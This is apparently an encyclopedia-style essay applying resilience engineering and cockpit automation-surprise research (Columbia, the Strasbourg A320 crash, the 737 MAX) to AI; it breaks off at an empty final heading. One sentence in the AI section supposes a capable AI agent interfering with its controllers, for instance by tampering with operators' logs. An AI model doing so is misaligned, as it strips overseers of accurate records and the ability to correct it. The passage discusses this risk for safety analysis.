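# Resilience engineering, graceful extensibility and automation surprises applied to AI

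## Safety as the ability to cope with the unexpected

Resilience engineering is the study and design of systems that can adapt to events they were not designed to handle. It took shape in the early 2000s among researchers who investigated accidents in fields such as spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power. Its best-known founders are David Woods, now professor emeritus of systems engineering at Ohio State University, and the safety theorist Erik Hollnagel. They hold that safety depends partly on removing known faults and partly on what people and machines can still do when something unplanned happens.

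### Two questions about safety

An engineer can make a dangerous plant safer by listing possible failures and working to prevent them, as oil refineries do methodically. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, describes how refinery staff rank known risks and decide which they can tolerate. If they cannot reduce a risk they rank as too high, even temporarily, they may have to shut down the whole plant. The largest risk they routinely accept from any single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death per year, about the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts far more risk for crewed spaceflight, up to 1 in 270 for a single mission.

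The engineer can also ask what will happen when something occurs that is not on the list. No calculation of this kind can answer that, because there is no event to assign a probability to. The engineer can, however, look at the slack in the system, such as spare staff and time, and at whether the people involved have practised working out together what they are facing. Woods gives the example of NASA's Mission Control in *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), an interview with the software magazine Increment. Controllers rehearsed anomalies all the time, and the particular failure in each rehearsal mattered less than the teamwork they practised.

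In that interview, Woods distinguishes reliability, robustness and extensibility. Reliability is a record of past performance, and it predicts the future only if the future resembles the past. Robustness is the ability to withstand threats that engineers already understand. Extensibility is the ability to stretch when an event goes beyond all plans, including contingency plans. Woods grants that people often misjudge even the threats they know about. When Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston, for example, it was the city's third year in a row with a "one-in-500-year" flood. Better statistics can correct such errors, but they help less with what Woods calls model surprise, where the world has changed and the model behind the statistics no longer fits it.

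The contrast with conventional safety work is easy to overstate. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, is the school's most persistent critic from within engineering. In *Safety III* (2020), she objects that the conventional safety work Hollnagel describes has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Woods wants to keep the list, but he complains that organisations under pressure to be efficient use up the slack they would need for anything not on it.

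### Why the list is never complete

A list of failures works best when each part of a machine fails in its own way and has little effect on the others, which is no longer true of complex systems. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) explains that engineers may understand every component and foresee how each one fails, yet not foresee how the components will interact once assembled. The organisations that build and run such systems also break down in ways nobody anticipated, which adds to the risk.

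Software makes this worse, because a small change in one place can have effects far away. Sillito and Pope (2024), in *Learning From Lessons Learned*, studied how software companies learn from outages. They begin with a team at a large technology company whose configuration change had unintended consequences for millions of users. The team wrote up the incident and planned fixes, but the engineers were still frustrated, because configuration changes kept causing incidents even though they had fixed each specific fault. At another company, several engineers looked at the change that had triggered the outage and dismissed it as irrelevant.

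Woods argues more generally that no list can be complete, because resources are always finite and change never stops. *There is no escape from the adaptive universe*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity by a reader of Woods's work, explains the consequences. Designers run short of time and staff, so they settle some matters by expediency, and later changes to the system undo the assumptions they did make carefully. Both premises are close to truisms. They establish that surprises will come, but not how often, or how much an organisation should spend to prepare for them.

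### Columbia and the founding of the school

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning from orbit on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after lift-off. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board established that the foam had breached the heat protection on the front edge of the left wing.

NASA had known about falling foam for more than twenty years. The original specification did not allow the tank to shed any debris, and the designers of the heat shield assumed that only tiny pieces would hit it. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. But the shuttle landed, and later shuttles kept landing with foam damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that with each success, engineers and managers worried less about the crew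 and came to think of foam as a repair job between flights. They classified strikes as "in-family", meaning within past experience, or as an "accepted risk". The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this habit the normalisation of deviance.

In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a piece of foam about a foot long broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank, near where the tank joins the shuttle, and gouged one of the booster rockets. NASA had classed every earlier foam loss it knew of from that spot as an anomaly, which had to be resolved or proved harmless before the next launch. This time managers asked for a study instead, and its due date slipped until after Columbia's mission. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that foam would not come off there again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reviewed the launch pictures and found that foam had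 come off there on about one flight in ten.

Schedule pressure also favored continuing to fly. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, and its standing with the White House and Congress depended on meeting that date. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. By late summer 2002, meeting the date required ten launches in less than 16 months, which left no time for a long halt to study foam. When pictures showed foam hitting Columbia, managers neither had the crew inspect the shuttle nor requested images of it in orbit. In 1988, after debris struck the shuttle Atlantis, Mission Control had asked the crew to inspect the damage on the second day of the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged NASA's management practices "as much a cause" of the accident as the foam.

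In *How to design a safety organization*, Woods (2012) interprets accidents like this one as late signs that a system had been growing brittle for years. Under pressure to produce, people first give up the work that serves long-term goals such as safety. Each sacrifice is small and nothing bad follows, so the safety margin shrinks without anyone deciding to shrink it. Evidence of the problem is scattered across departments, and nobody sees enough of it to doubt the official account.

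Columbia is an awkward example of an unlisted failure, though, because foam was on NASA's list of hazards and had its own numbered report. In 1990 two risk analysts, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback, had even used conventional probability methods to estimate the chance of losing a shuttle through failure of its heat tiles. They put it at about 1 in 1,000 per mission, with debris accounting for about 40 per cent of that risk. In the Board's view, NASA never made full use of their work. A critic can fairly say that ordinary hazard analysis, taken seriously, might have saved the crew. The case supports the narrower claim that NASA had a process for analysing hazards when it designed a system or changed a part, but none for revising the analysis when flights contradicted its assumptions. The foam entry stayed on the list as evidence against its analysis accumulated, and NASA had lost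 the ability to notice.

Woods began working on the idea before Columbia. He told the podcast Profound that he first proposed resilience after NASA lost exploration missions in 1999. An independent review of those losses described an organisation that, under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper", rewarded people for cutting corners without realising it. A U.S. Senate subcommittee that examined NASA's troubles in the same period suspected that "the real culprit may be management". After Columbia, Woods advised the investigation, and on 29 October 2003 he testified to Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *The Future of NASA* (2016), lists him as a witness alongside NASA's administrator and the Board's chairman.

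Congressional staff then asked Woods how to design a safety organisation on his principles. He says the question caught him "completely off guard". He concluded that a safety office must be independent enough to challenge senior managers, yet involved in daily decisions. It must also know how the work is really done and give managers information they can act on. Woods concedes that these requirements conflict, because an office that keeps challenging managers is soon shut out of their decisions. He also admits that organisations most need to invest in safety when they feel least able to.

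The first Resilience Engineering Symposium took place in Söderköping, Sweden, on 25–29 October 2004, according to Abrahamsson (2013), in *Proceedings of the fourth Resilience Engineering Symposium*. Two years later, Hollnagel and Rigaud (2006), in *Proceedings of the second resilience engineering symposium*, contrasted resilience engineering with a conventional approach that they saw as dominated by hindsight, error counts and probabilities. They wanted to help organisations keep revising their models of risk while under economic pressure, which is roughly what NASA had failed to do.

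### The school's vocabulary

Brittleness is a tendency to fail suddenly when events reach or pass the limits of what a system can handle. A commuter who changes trains with two minutes to spare has a brittle journey. It works every morning until the first train runs three minutes late and the commuter misses the connection, which adds an hour to the trip.

Authority is what an automated system may do without a person's approval. A car that beeps when it drifts out of its lane has no authority over the steering, but one that steers itself back has some. The supervisor is the person who watches the automation and has to step in when it goes wrong, like a driver using cruise control.

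Joint activity is work in which people and machines depend on each other and must adjust to each other. When someone drives with satellite navigation, for example, the device plots a new route if the driver misses a turn, and the driver has to overrule the device if it directs the car towards a closed road. The trip can go wrong even when the device is working properly and the driver is fit to drive.

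Three of the school's ideas build on these terms. Hollnagel's Safety-II defines safety as having as many things as possible go right under varying conditions, rather than as few as possible go wrong. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its supervisors did not expect and cannot readily explain. Graceful extensibility, the opposite of brittleness, is a system's ability to stretch its capacity when surprises challenge its limits.

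### Why the school bears on AI

Developers train modern AI systems on examples instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and sooner or later a system meets a situation unlike any of those examples. Nobody can list such situations beforehand, so AI safety has to account for unlisted events. How much a wrong response matters depends on the system's authority. A person has time to notice a mistake in advice, but may not when the system acts on its own. In a set of lecture slides, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) predicts that people will delegate more authority to machines as they become more capable, and that misbehaviour will therefore do more harm. He stresses the danger of literal-minded automation, an idea he takes from a 1950 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Such a machine acts correctly on its model of the world but cannot detect when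 that model is wrong. Woods accuses the industry of "racing toward safety and systems engineering malpractice". Much of the evidence in the slides comes from aircraft, and how far it applies to learned systems remains to be shown.

Engineers outside the school also want to judge the whole system, not just the AI model. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), its fellow Jeffrey Snover concluded from a workshop on STAMP, Leveson's rival method, that talk of "AI safety" treats AI as a system when it is only a component of one. The LessWrong essay *Engineering a safer world*, which borrows its title from a book by Leveson, points to a difficulty that neither tradition had to face with foam or fuel tanks. A capable AI agent can interfere with the people and institutions meant to control it, for example by tampering with the logs its operators rely on.

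Giving automation more authority may make people and machines together better able to handle events nobody anticipated, or it may remove the slack and understanding they need to do so. Both have happened in cockpits, hospitals and software companies. The dispute is over whether engineers can use resilience engineering to predict which will happen, and whether it does this any better than hazard analysis, which it was meant to improve on.

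## Airliner cockpits: how automation surprises were found

Airline pilots had used autopilots for decades before the 1980s, mostly to hold a height or a heading. Manufacturers then added the flight management computer, which stores a whole route and can steer, climb, descend and set engine power to follow it. Pilots began to spend much of a flight programming computers and monitoring them. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* credits the new systems with far fewer errors from fatigue and with precise, consistent navigation. But pilots also reported unexpected behavior from aircraft that had no faults.

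### Early warnings

Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher who worked with NASA, anticipated some of the problems with cockpit automation. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) lists the questions that Wiener and Renwick Curry raised in a 1980 NASA report. They asked whether someone monitoring a machine notices a failure as well as someone controlling it, and whether someone who has been monitoring needs time to warm up before taking over. They also asked how fast unused flying skills fade and how many false alarms are too many.

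Three years later, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the general argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was about industrial plants. She thought automation might expand the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable. But designers make mistakes too, and the operator has to deal with the results. Designers also leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate, which usually includes emergencies.

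The operator is badly placed to handle those emergencies. The machine does the routine work that used to keep the operator in practice, so the operator's skills fade. Someone who has not been controlling the process also knows less about its current state. The operator still has to watch for rare failures, which people do poorly over long periods. Bainbridge's last irony is that the best automation may need the most operator training, because its operators seldom have to step in.

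Her paper is a five-page argument with no experiment, but examples have since appeared in aviation. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation* explains that pilots who always let the computer control engine power can lose the habit of checking their speed. In 2009 the crew of a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam did not notice that the engines were idling and then mishandled a last-minute attempt to recover.

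### What researchers found in cockpits

Wiener studied the new "glass cockpit" airliners, which replaced many dials with screens, and published his findings through NASA in 1989. Woods and Nadine Sarter, an aviation researcher, followed with studies between 1992 and 1997. They collected airline pilots' experiences with the flight management system and the Airbus A320, ran an experiment on how well pilots understood the system, and observed crews on complete simulated flights.

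Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, combine this work with other researchers' surveys and incident reports. They describe the evidence as a funnel. In a simulator, researchers can watch coordination between crews and automation break down. The same breakdowns happen occasionally on ordinary flights, usually without harm, but they contribute significantly to a few near misses and accidents. The paper paraphrases what pilots said and gives no counts, so it is better evidence of how surprises happen than of how often.

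A team at the FAA, the U.S. aviation regulator, counted how often different problems appeared in accident and incident reports. Woods and Sarter were both members. Gawron gives the team's 1996 figures: 28 per cent of the reports involved incorrect settings, 15 per cent involved improper use of systems, and only 6 per cent involved a lack of mode awareness, meaning that the crew did not know which mode the automation was in. The team had expected more reports of poor mode awareness, and suggested that people find it hard to report something they were not aware of.

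### How a surprise builds up

A mode is a setting that determines what a given command will do. In a car, pressing the accelerator moves the car forwards or backwards depending on the gear. An airliner's automation has many modes, and they accumulate as manufacturers add features to suit different customers. Training departments told Woods and Sarter that they taught pilots a basic set of modes and left them to learn the rest on the job. Modes that served the same purpose had different names in different aircraft.

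The automation can also change modes without the pilot selecting a new one, in response to its sensors or to something the pilot did for another reason. These are called indirect mode changes. In September 1994, an Airbus A310 approaching Paris-Orly exceeded the speed limit for its flaps, which triggered a switch to a mode for changing altitude. According to Gawron, the automatic throttle then increased power and the tail trimmed fully nose-up, for reasons that remained unknown. The crew pushed the nose down to stay on their path but could not counteract the trim, and the aircraft stalled before they recovered it.

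When the automation changes mode, a few letters change on the main flight display, but pilots often miss this. One pilot told Woods and Sarter that changes "can always sneak in unless you stare at it". A crew that misses a change is mistaken about what the automation is set up to do. They may act on that mistaken belief for some time, because an aircraft can behave the same way in two modes until it reaches the point where the modes diverge.

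Crews generally discovered automation surprises from the aircraft's behaviour, and seldom from the displays. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started descending, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then the crew might have little time to correct it.

Surprises also tend to come when crews are busiest. When events move faster or are more unusual, crews have more to monitor, discuss and work out. If the automation also needs attention, it needs the most at those same moments, a problem Wiener called clumsy automation. The FAA team quoted one pilot's report of missing a required altitude by 1,000 feet while the captain was trying to program the flight management computer.

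### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

Woods and Sarter described such automation as "strong", sometimes "silent" and "difficult to direct" when time is short. Strong automation has a lot of authority and can carry out long sequences of actions without further instructions. Silent automation gives users little sign of what it is doing or how close it is to its limits. Automation is difficult to direct if users need many steps to get what they want, or can only choose between leaving it alone and switching it off.

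An accident in February 1985 shows what can happen when automation can act powerfully without telling the crew what it is doing. A China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power in one engine near San Francisco, and the autopilot compensated until it reached the limit of its control. Gawron notes that this hid the approaching loss of control from the crew. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft went into a high-speed dive before the crew recovered it. Woods and Sarter compare such cases with a good human team, in which the person flying would have said that the aircraft was getting harder to control.

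Wiener noted the questions pilots asked when they described incidents, and Woods and Sarter extended his list. Pilots wanted to know what the automation was doing, why it had done that, what it would do next and how they had got into the current mode. These questions work as a test of observability, which is how easily a supervisor can see the answers. If trained users still have to ask, the displays are inadequate. The same test applies to AI coding agents, whose supervisors also have to follow long sequences of actions.

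More data does not necessarily help pilots. Woods and Sarter distinguish data that is present on the panel from data that a busy person can make sense of. They judge a display by whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for. They admire the moving map, which lets pilots see at a glance where the aircraft is heading, and want something similar for the aircraft's vertical path. They are wary of adding an alarm for each known problem, because crews would then be unable to pick out the alarm that mattered.

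Woods and Sarter also want automation to be redirectable, meaning that a supervisor can easily change what it is doing without switching it off. Designers commonly let people interrupt a machine and take over the whole task. Woods and Sarter object that the person then takes charge of a worsening situation and loses the machine's help at the same moment. They would rather let the user correct part of the machine's plan and have it continue, though they admit that finding out which corrections people need to make takes careful study.

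### The crash near Strasbourg

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives the captain's experience on the A320 as 162 hours and the co-pilot's as 61. The investigating commission cited an estimate that pilots need about 800 hours in such an aircraft to form a clear idea of what they do and do not know about it.

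The captain had planned a familiar approach guided by a radio beam. Air traffic control warned that this would cause a delay, so the crew accepted an approach to another runway. For this approach, they had to set the rate of descent themselves. The captain noted that the path sloped down at 3.3 degrees.

Pilots could set the A320's autopilot to descend at a chosen angle or a chosen vertical speed. Both modes used the same knob and the same small display window, and a separate button switched between them. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "-33". If a pilot forgot to press the button, or pressed it without effect, the autopilot would treat a number meant as an angle as a vertical speed, or the reverse.

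A 3.3-degree descent is much slower than one at 3,300 feet a minute. An aircraft's rate of descent is its forward speed multiplied by the tangent of its descent angle. At 145 knots, a typical approach speed, an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet a minute, and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577, so it descends at roughly 850 feet a minute, about a quarter of 3,300. The Air Inter aircraft was moving faster when it started down, at about 170 knots over the ground, so the correct rate would have been about 990 feet a minute. At 170 knots, a descent of 3,300 feet a minute is a slope of almost 11 degrees.

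No recorder had stored which mode was active, so the commission worked it out by simulation. In the angle mode, even the steepest angle the panel accepted produced a descent of only about 3,050 feet a minute, clearly less than the recorded rate. The autopilot was also designed so that, in the conditions of that flight, it would begin to ease off its nose-down command when the aircraft was within 1,050 feet a minute of the target descent rate. The recording showed this happening at about 2,250 feet a minute, which implies a target of 3,300.

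That explains what the autopilot was doing, but not why. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a later account of the accident, lists the explanations the commission did not rule out. The commission considered a mistake over the mode or the displayed value quite probable, and a fault in the control panel very improbable. It could not show that the panel's layout had caused the crash, but according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, it concluded that the design could have contributed.

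By the official report's timings, the crew had 59 seconds between the start of the descent and the impact, although the FAA's account says about 45. Several displays could have alerted them:

- The letters that named the mode were about a third of the size of the digits beside them.
- The main flight display drew a box around a new mode for ten seconds, but pilots could read the mode only if they looked almost straight at it. It did not show the selected vertical speed at all.
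- The vertical speed needle stopped at 2,000 feet a minute. Beyond that, pilots had to read two digits, which turned amber about 40 seconds before the impact.
- The flight director, which guides the pilot's steering, showed its bars neatly centred. The aircraft was following its instructions exactly, so this display suggested that all was well.

Both pilots were concentrating on the aircraft's sideways position because they had joined the approach path badly. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain extended the airbrakes. He had evidently seen the speed rising but did not ask why. The aircraft struck the mountain at about 2,620 feet. The research group RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* gives the normal height at that point as 4,300 feet.

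Earlier flights had already revealed the problem, as with the foam on the space shuttle. Gawron lists an A320 that almost landed three miles short of Gatwick in July 1988, after its crew programmed a three-degree path while in vertical speed mode. In June 1990 a pilot approaching San Diego set 3,000 feet a minute instead of 3.0 degrees, and the aircraft went well below its proper path before the crew caught the mistake. During the A320's certification tests, observers recorded 81 crew errors on 50 test flights and 16 on 20 simulator flights, but none pointed to confusion over modes. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism adds that investigators could no longer tell for certain which modes the test crews had used.

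A ground-proximity warning might have saved the aircraft. Air Inter had not fitted the system, partly because trials in the 1970s had produced many false alarms. The commission calculated that a useful alarm would have sounded about 18 seconds before impact, and that an average crew needed about 13 seconds to react and stop the descent. But it declined to conclude that the alarm would have saved the aircraft. Earlier in the same approach, an older version of the system would have given a false alarm lasting two minutes, and a crew who had learned to ignore it there would probably have ignored the real warning too.

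Airbus later changed the display to show a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "-3300". Years later, a court acquitted Bernard Ziegler, Airbus's former chief engineer, of charges over the aircraft's design, Flight International reported.

### Inattentive pilots or a confusing system

The two pilots at Strasbourg barely talked, and the co-pilot called out none of the six mode changes he should have. Even so, Woods and Sarter think a mode error takes both a person who loses track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently in each mode. They quote a 1997 presentation on Airbus's view of human factors that attributed crashes of "trouble free aircraft" to clear misuse of automation. They reject that explanation, but they do not want to blame designers instead.

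Researchers have since developed both positions into theories. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed surprises to complacency, in which people come to trust automation too much, check it less and lose track of what is happening. On this view, the remedy is to make the individual more vigilant, chiefly through training. In 2016, Rankin, Woltjer and Field instead attributed surprises to a breakdown in sense-making, the continuous work of fitting what one observes to what one expects. A crew may overlook signs that do not fit their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. Rankin and colleagues would have pilots practise with ambiguous and conflicting information. Their account also gives designers a reason to make automation easier to understand.

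De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, tested the two theories with a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, 180 of whom described a recent surprise. They reasoned that if complacency were the cause, a surprise should sharply reduce trust, and a warning system or a colleague should often alert the pilot to it. But 59 per cent of the pilots said their trust had not changed, and 89 per cent had noticed the surprise themselves. Pilots could name more than one cause, and only 38 of the 315 causes they gave were excessive trust or complacency.

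De Boer and Dekker conclude that sense-making fits better, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Pilots cannot reliably report their own complacency, or report a surprise they never noticed. They most often named a system malfunction as the cause, in 63 per cent of cases. De Boer and Dekker count these answers as misunderstandings of the system, and so as evidence for sense-making, because certified equipment rarely fails. They may be right, but the answers themselves support neither theory.

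An older experiment also complicates the idea that automation simply makes pilots inattentive. Gawron describes a 1976 study in which seven pilots flew approaches in a Boeing 737 simulator. They spent 73 per cent of the time looking at the flight director when flying by hand. With the autopilot flying, they spent 50 per cent on it and looked at more of the other instruments. Seven pilots are too few to settle the question.

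The case for changing the design holds whichever theory is right. Woods and Sarter found that telling pilots to watch or call out the mode display generally does not work. The change to "-3300" helps every later crew, however vigilant they are. Training is limited because airlines under cost pressure tend to shorten it as automation improves, the reverse of what Bainbridge recommended. Existing courses also don't cover some surprises. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) discusses an accident for which the crew had no appropriate training or written guidance, and probably no experience to draw on. Redesign is limited too, because engineers can remove a confusion only after somebody has recognised it.

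### Frequent surprises, few accidents

None of this means that automation has made flying more dangerous. *Aircraft automation and human performance* (Hörhager, 2025) notes that accident rates are falling and that most pilots regard automation favourably. Some automation has clearly prevented accidents. US airliners flew into the ground under control an average of 2.8 times a year in the five years before 1975, when the United States began to require ground-proximity warnings. The FAA counts only three such accidents from 1979 to 1989. The French commission accepted that the warnings accounted for part of the fall.

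Surprises are nevertheless common. *Automation surprise*, by de Boer and Hurts, also reports on the Dutch survey, which found about three surprises per pilot per year. The typical respondent flew 28 flights a month, so this is very roughly one surprise per hundred flights. About 90 per cent of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one damaged an aircraft. Avi-Go's news summary, *Automation Surprise*, describes another survey, in which 145 pilots averaged two mode confusions a year.

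The summary also cites a 2013 FAA review, which found that surprises played a part in 23 per cent of the accidents it examined and 45 per cent of the incidents. Errors in manual flying played a part in 60 per cent of the accidents. Because these percentages cover only accidents and incidents that happened, they cannot show how many accidents automation has caused or prevented overall.

Woods and Sarter argued that few surprises end badly because skilled crews work around clumsy automation, and a surprise becomes dangerous only when several other things also go wrong. This is plausible but hard to test, because a good safety record can always be credited to skilled pilots and a bad one blamed on poor automation. They did not claim that the danger was growing, and wrote that only future data would show whether it was. Hörhager studied 496 pilot reports from 2017 to 2024 and still found missed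 altitudes, unstable approaches and programming errors. But pilots file these reports voluntarily, so they can't be used to determine whether such surprises have become rarer.

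## The Boeing 737 MAX: powerful automation acting on a false reading

The pilots Woods and Sarter studied lost track of automation they knew about. In October 2018, the crew of Lion Air flight 610, a new Boeing 737 MAX, fought a function called MCAS that Boeing had left out of their manuals. A false sensor reading caused MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down again and again, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A false reading also triggered MCAS repeatedly on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

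### What MCAS was for

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wings stall, losing much of their lift. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests showed that they were likely to worsen its handling at high angles of attack. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the Lion Air crash, explains that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. Certification rules did not allow the controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

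MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves hinged panels called elevators on the stabiliser's rear edge. They can also trim the aircraft, using electric switches to tilt the whole stabiliser so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing. MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down if the angle of attack was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. A stabiliser far out of trim can overpower the elevators.

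The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. Flight tests showed that it needed to move the stabiliser further at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could tilt only 4.2 degrees nose-down from level, and KNKT calculated that two uncorrected activations would move it as far as it could go.

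On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted any automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this feature while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work even when a pilot was pulling back. Pilots could still stop MCAS with their trim switches, which was the natural response. But using the switches also reset MCAS, so it activated again five seconds after they released them if the sensor still gave a high reading.

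Pilots did not know any of this. In March 2016 Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the flight crew manual and out of the list of differences that 737 pilots had to learn, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that crews would not encounter it in normal flying, and that existing procedures covered any failure.

### The same fault on two Lion Air flights

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it.

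Before that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain discussed the new sensor with the engineer. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and did not stop. MCAS then activated 12 times. The captain asked an off-duty pilot on board to help. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the crew used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, trimmed with a hand wheel instead, and flew on to Jakarta. The captain then reported the speed and altitude warnings and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. Engineers in Jakarta worked on the faults he had listed and released the aircraft.

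The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft as flight 610. The certified design included an alert for when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. The co-pilot searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist while the captain flew. The crew countered 21 MCAS activations in just over five minutes, according to the flight recorder's timings.

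The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The co-pilot trimmed too briefly, and the stabiliser went from 5.4 to 0.3 in under a minute, on a scale where zero is fully nose-down. He was soon pulling on the control column with up to 103 pounds of force, although the regulations allow for no more than 75. The aircraft crashed about a minute after he took over.

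Another crew had survived the same fault the evening before. They had an extra pilot and knew about the sensor, which fits Woods's view that slack and shared understanding help when no procedure obviously applies. But their report was incomplete, so the next crew did not know what they had learned.

### Why the recovery failed in Ethiopia

On 6 November 2018 Boeing issued a bulletin about nose-down trim caused by a false angle-of-attack reading. It directed pilots to the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, which involves disconnecting the trim motor and trimming by hand, as the first Lion Air crew had done.

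The Ethiopian crew did disconnect the motor quickly. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the official Ethiopian account, records that shortly after take-off the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. MCAS first activated when the flaps were up, and it moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds. The captain trimmed back for about two seconds. MCAS activated again, and he trimmed back for nine seconds. The first officer, who had only 361 flying hours, suggested the cutout switches. The crew used them about 38 seconds after the first activation, and the stabiliser did not move when MCAS sent a third command.

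But it had stopped at 2.3 units, well short of where it needed to be, and the pilots had to hold the nose up with an average force of 94 pounds. They were also flying very fast. The flight management computer had detected that the left and right airspeeds disagreed and had stopped sending valid commands to the automatic throttle. The pilots got no alert, only a display that still read "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1". The engines stayed near take-off power, and the aircraft soon exceeded its maximum speed of 340 knots.

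When the first officer tried to trim by hand, he said it was not working. Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, explain that the air pressing on the tail was too strong for the trim wheel to overcome, and they attribute this to the speed of a dive that MCAS had commanded. But the recorder data in EAIB's report show that the aircraft climbed from 1,500 to 6,200 feet above the airfield between the cutout and the final dive, although its nose was rising and falling. It was not yet in a dive, but it was going too fast and its stabiliser was too far out of trim.

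The crew reconnected the motor about two and a half minutes after disconnecting it, then made two brief trim inputs. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS activated for the fourth time and moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. The aircraft dived, and the recording ended 23 seconds after that activation began.

Investigators disagreed about the pilots' role. Flightradar24 reported that the Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS as the probable cause, and that their American and French counterparts took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. The NTSB (2023), the US accident investigator, objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to human performance. The objection has some merit. Boeing's bulletin mentioned that pilots could relieve the column forces with the electric switches before disconnecting the motor, and a longer input would have made the aircraft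 far easier to fly. The crew could also have reduced power, but the stick shaker was warning them throughout that they were close to a stall, which is a reason to keep the speed up.

### Literal-minded automation

Dekker and Woods argue that MCAS did what its designers intended, but for a situation the aircraft was not in. Its input indicated that the nose was dangerously high, and pushing it down would have been the right response if that were true, but the aircraft was flying normally. This makes MCAS a clear case of literal-minded automation. After the crashes, some people said that the automation had not failed. Dekker and Woods think they could say this only by treating MCAS as the software alone and leaving out the sensor, the alerts and the pilots' means of control.

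Other systems on the Ethiopian aircraft made the same kind of error. The crew managed to engage the autopilot for 32 seconds. The autopilot used a minimum safe speed calculated from the false reading, so it registered the aircraft as too slow and lowered the nose to accelerate. Later the stall-warning computer calculated a minimum speed higher than the aircraft's maximum speed. A person who saw both numbers would know that one must be wrong, but EAIB found that the computer neither raised an alert nor rejected the figure.

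The warning behind this idea comes from Norbert Wiener's 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Wiener wrote that a decision-making machine would be completely literal-minded if it could not learn, and that people should not let it decide for them until they had examined how it acts. He did not think learning would remove the danger, because a machine that learns might still make decisions people would not accept. He also retold the story of the monkey's paw, in which a family wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for their son's death. The danger in that story comes from a badly stated wish. MCAS had a reasonable purpose but acted on a false sensor reading, so Dekker and Woods have stretched Wiener's idea to cover a different failure.

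MCAS also fits the older description of automation as strong, silent and difficult to direct. Dekker and Woods write that it had about twice as much effect on the aircraft's pitch as the pilots' elevators. No display showed that it was active. The cutout switches stopped it but also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so the Ethiopian crew could not switch off MCAS without losing the tool they needed to undo what it had done. Dekker and Woods overstate its strength when they write that MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than pilots could counter with the trim switches. KNKT found that the switches could stop or reverse it at any time; MCAS wore crews down by activating repeatedly.

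### Was it an ordinary design failure?

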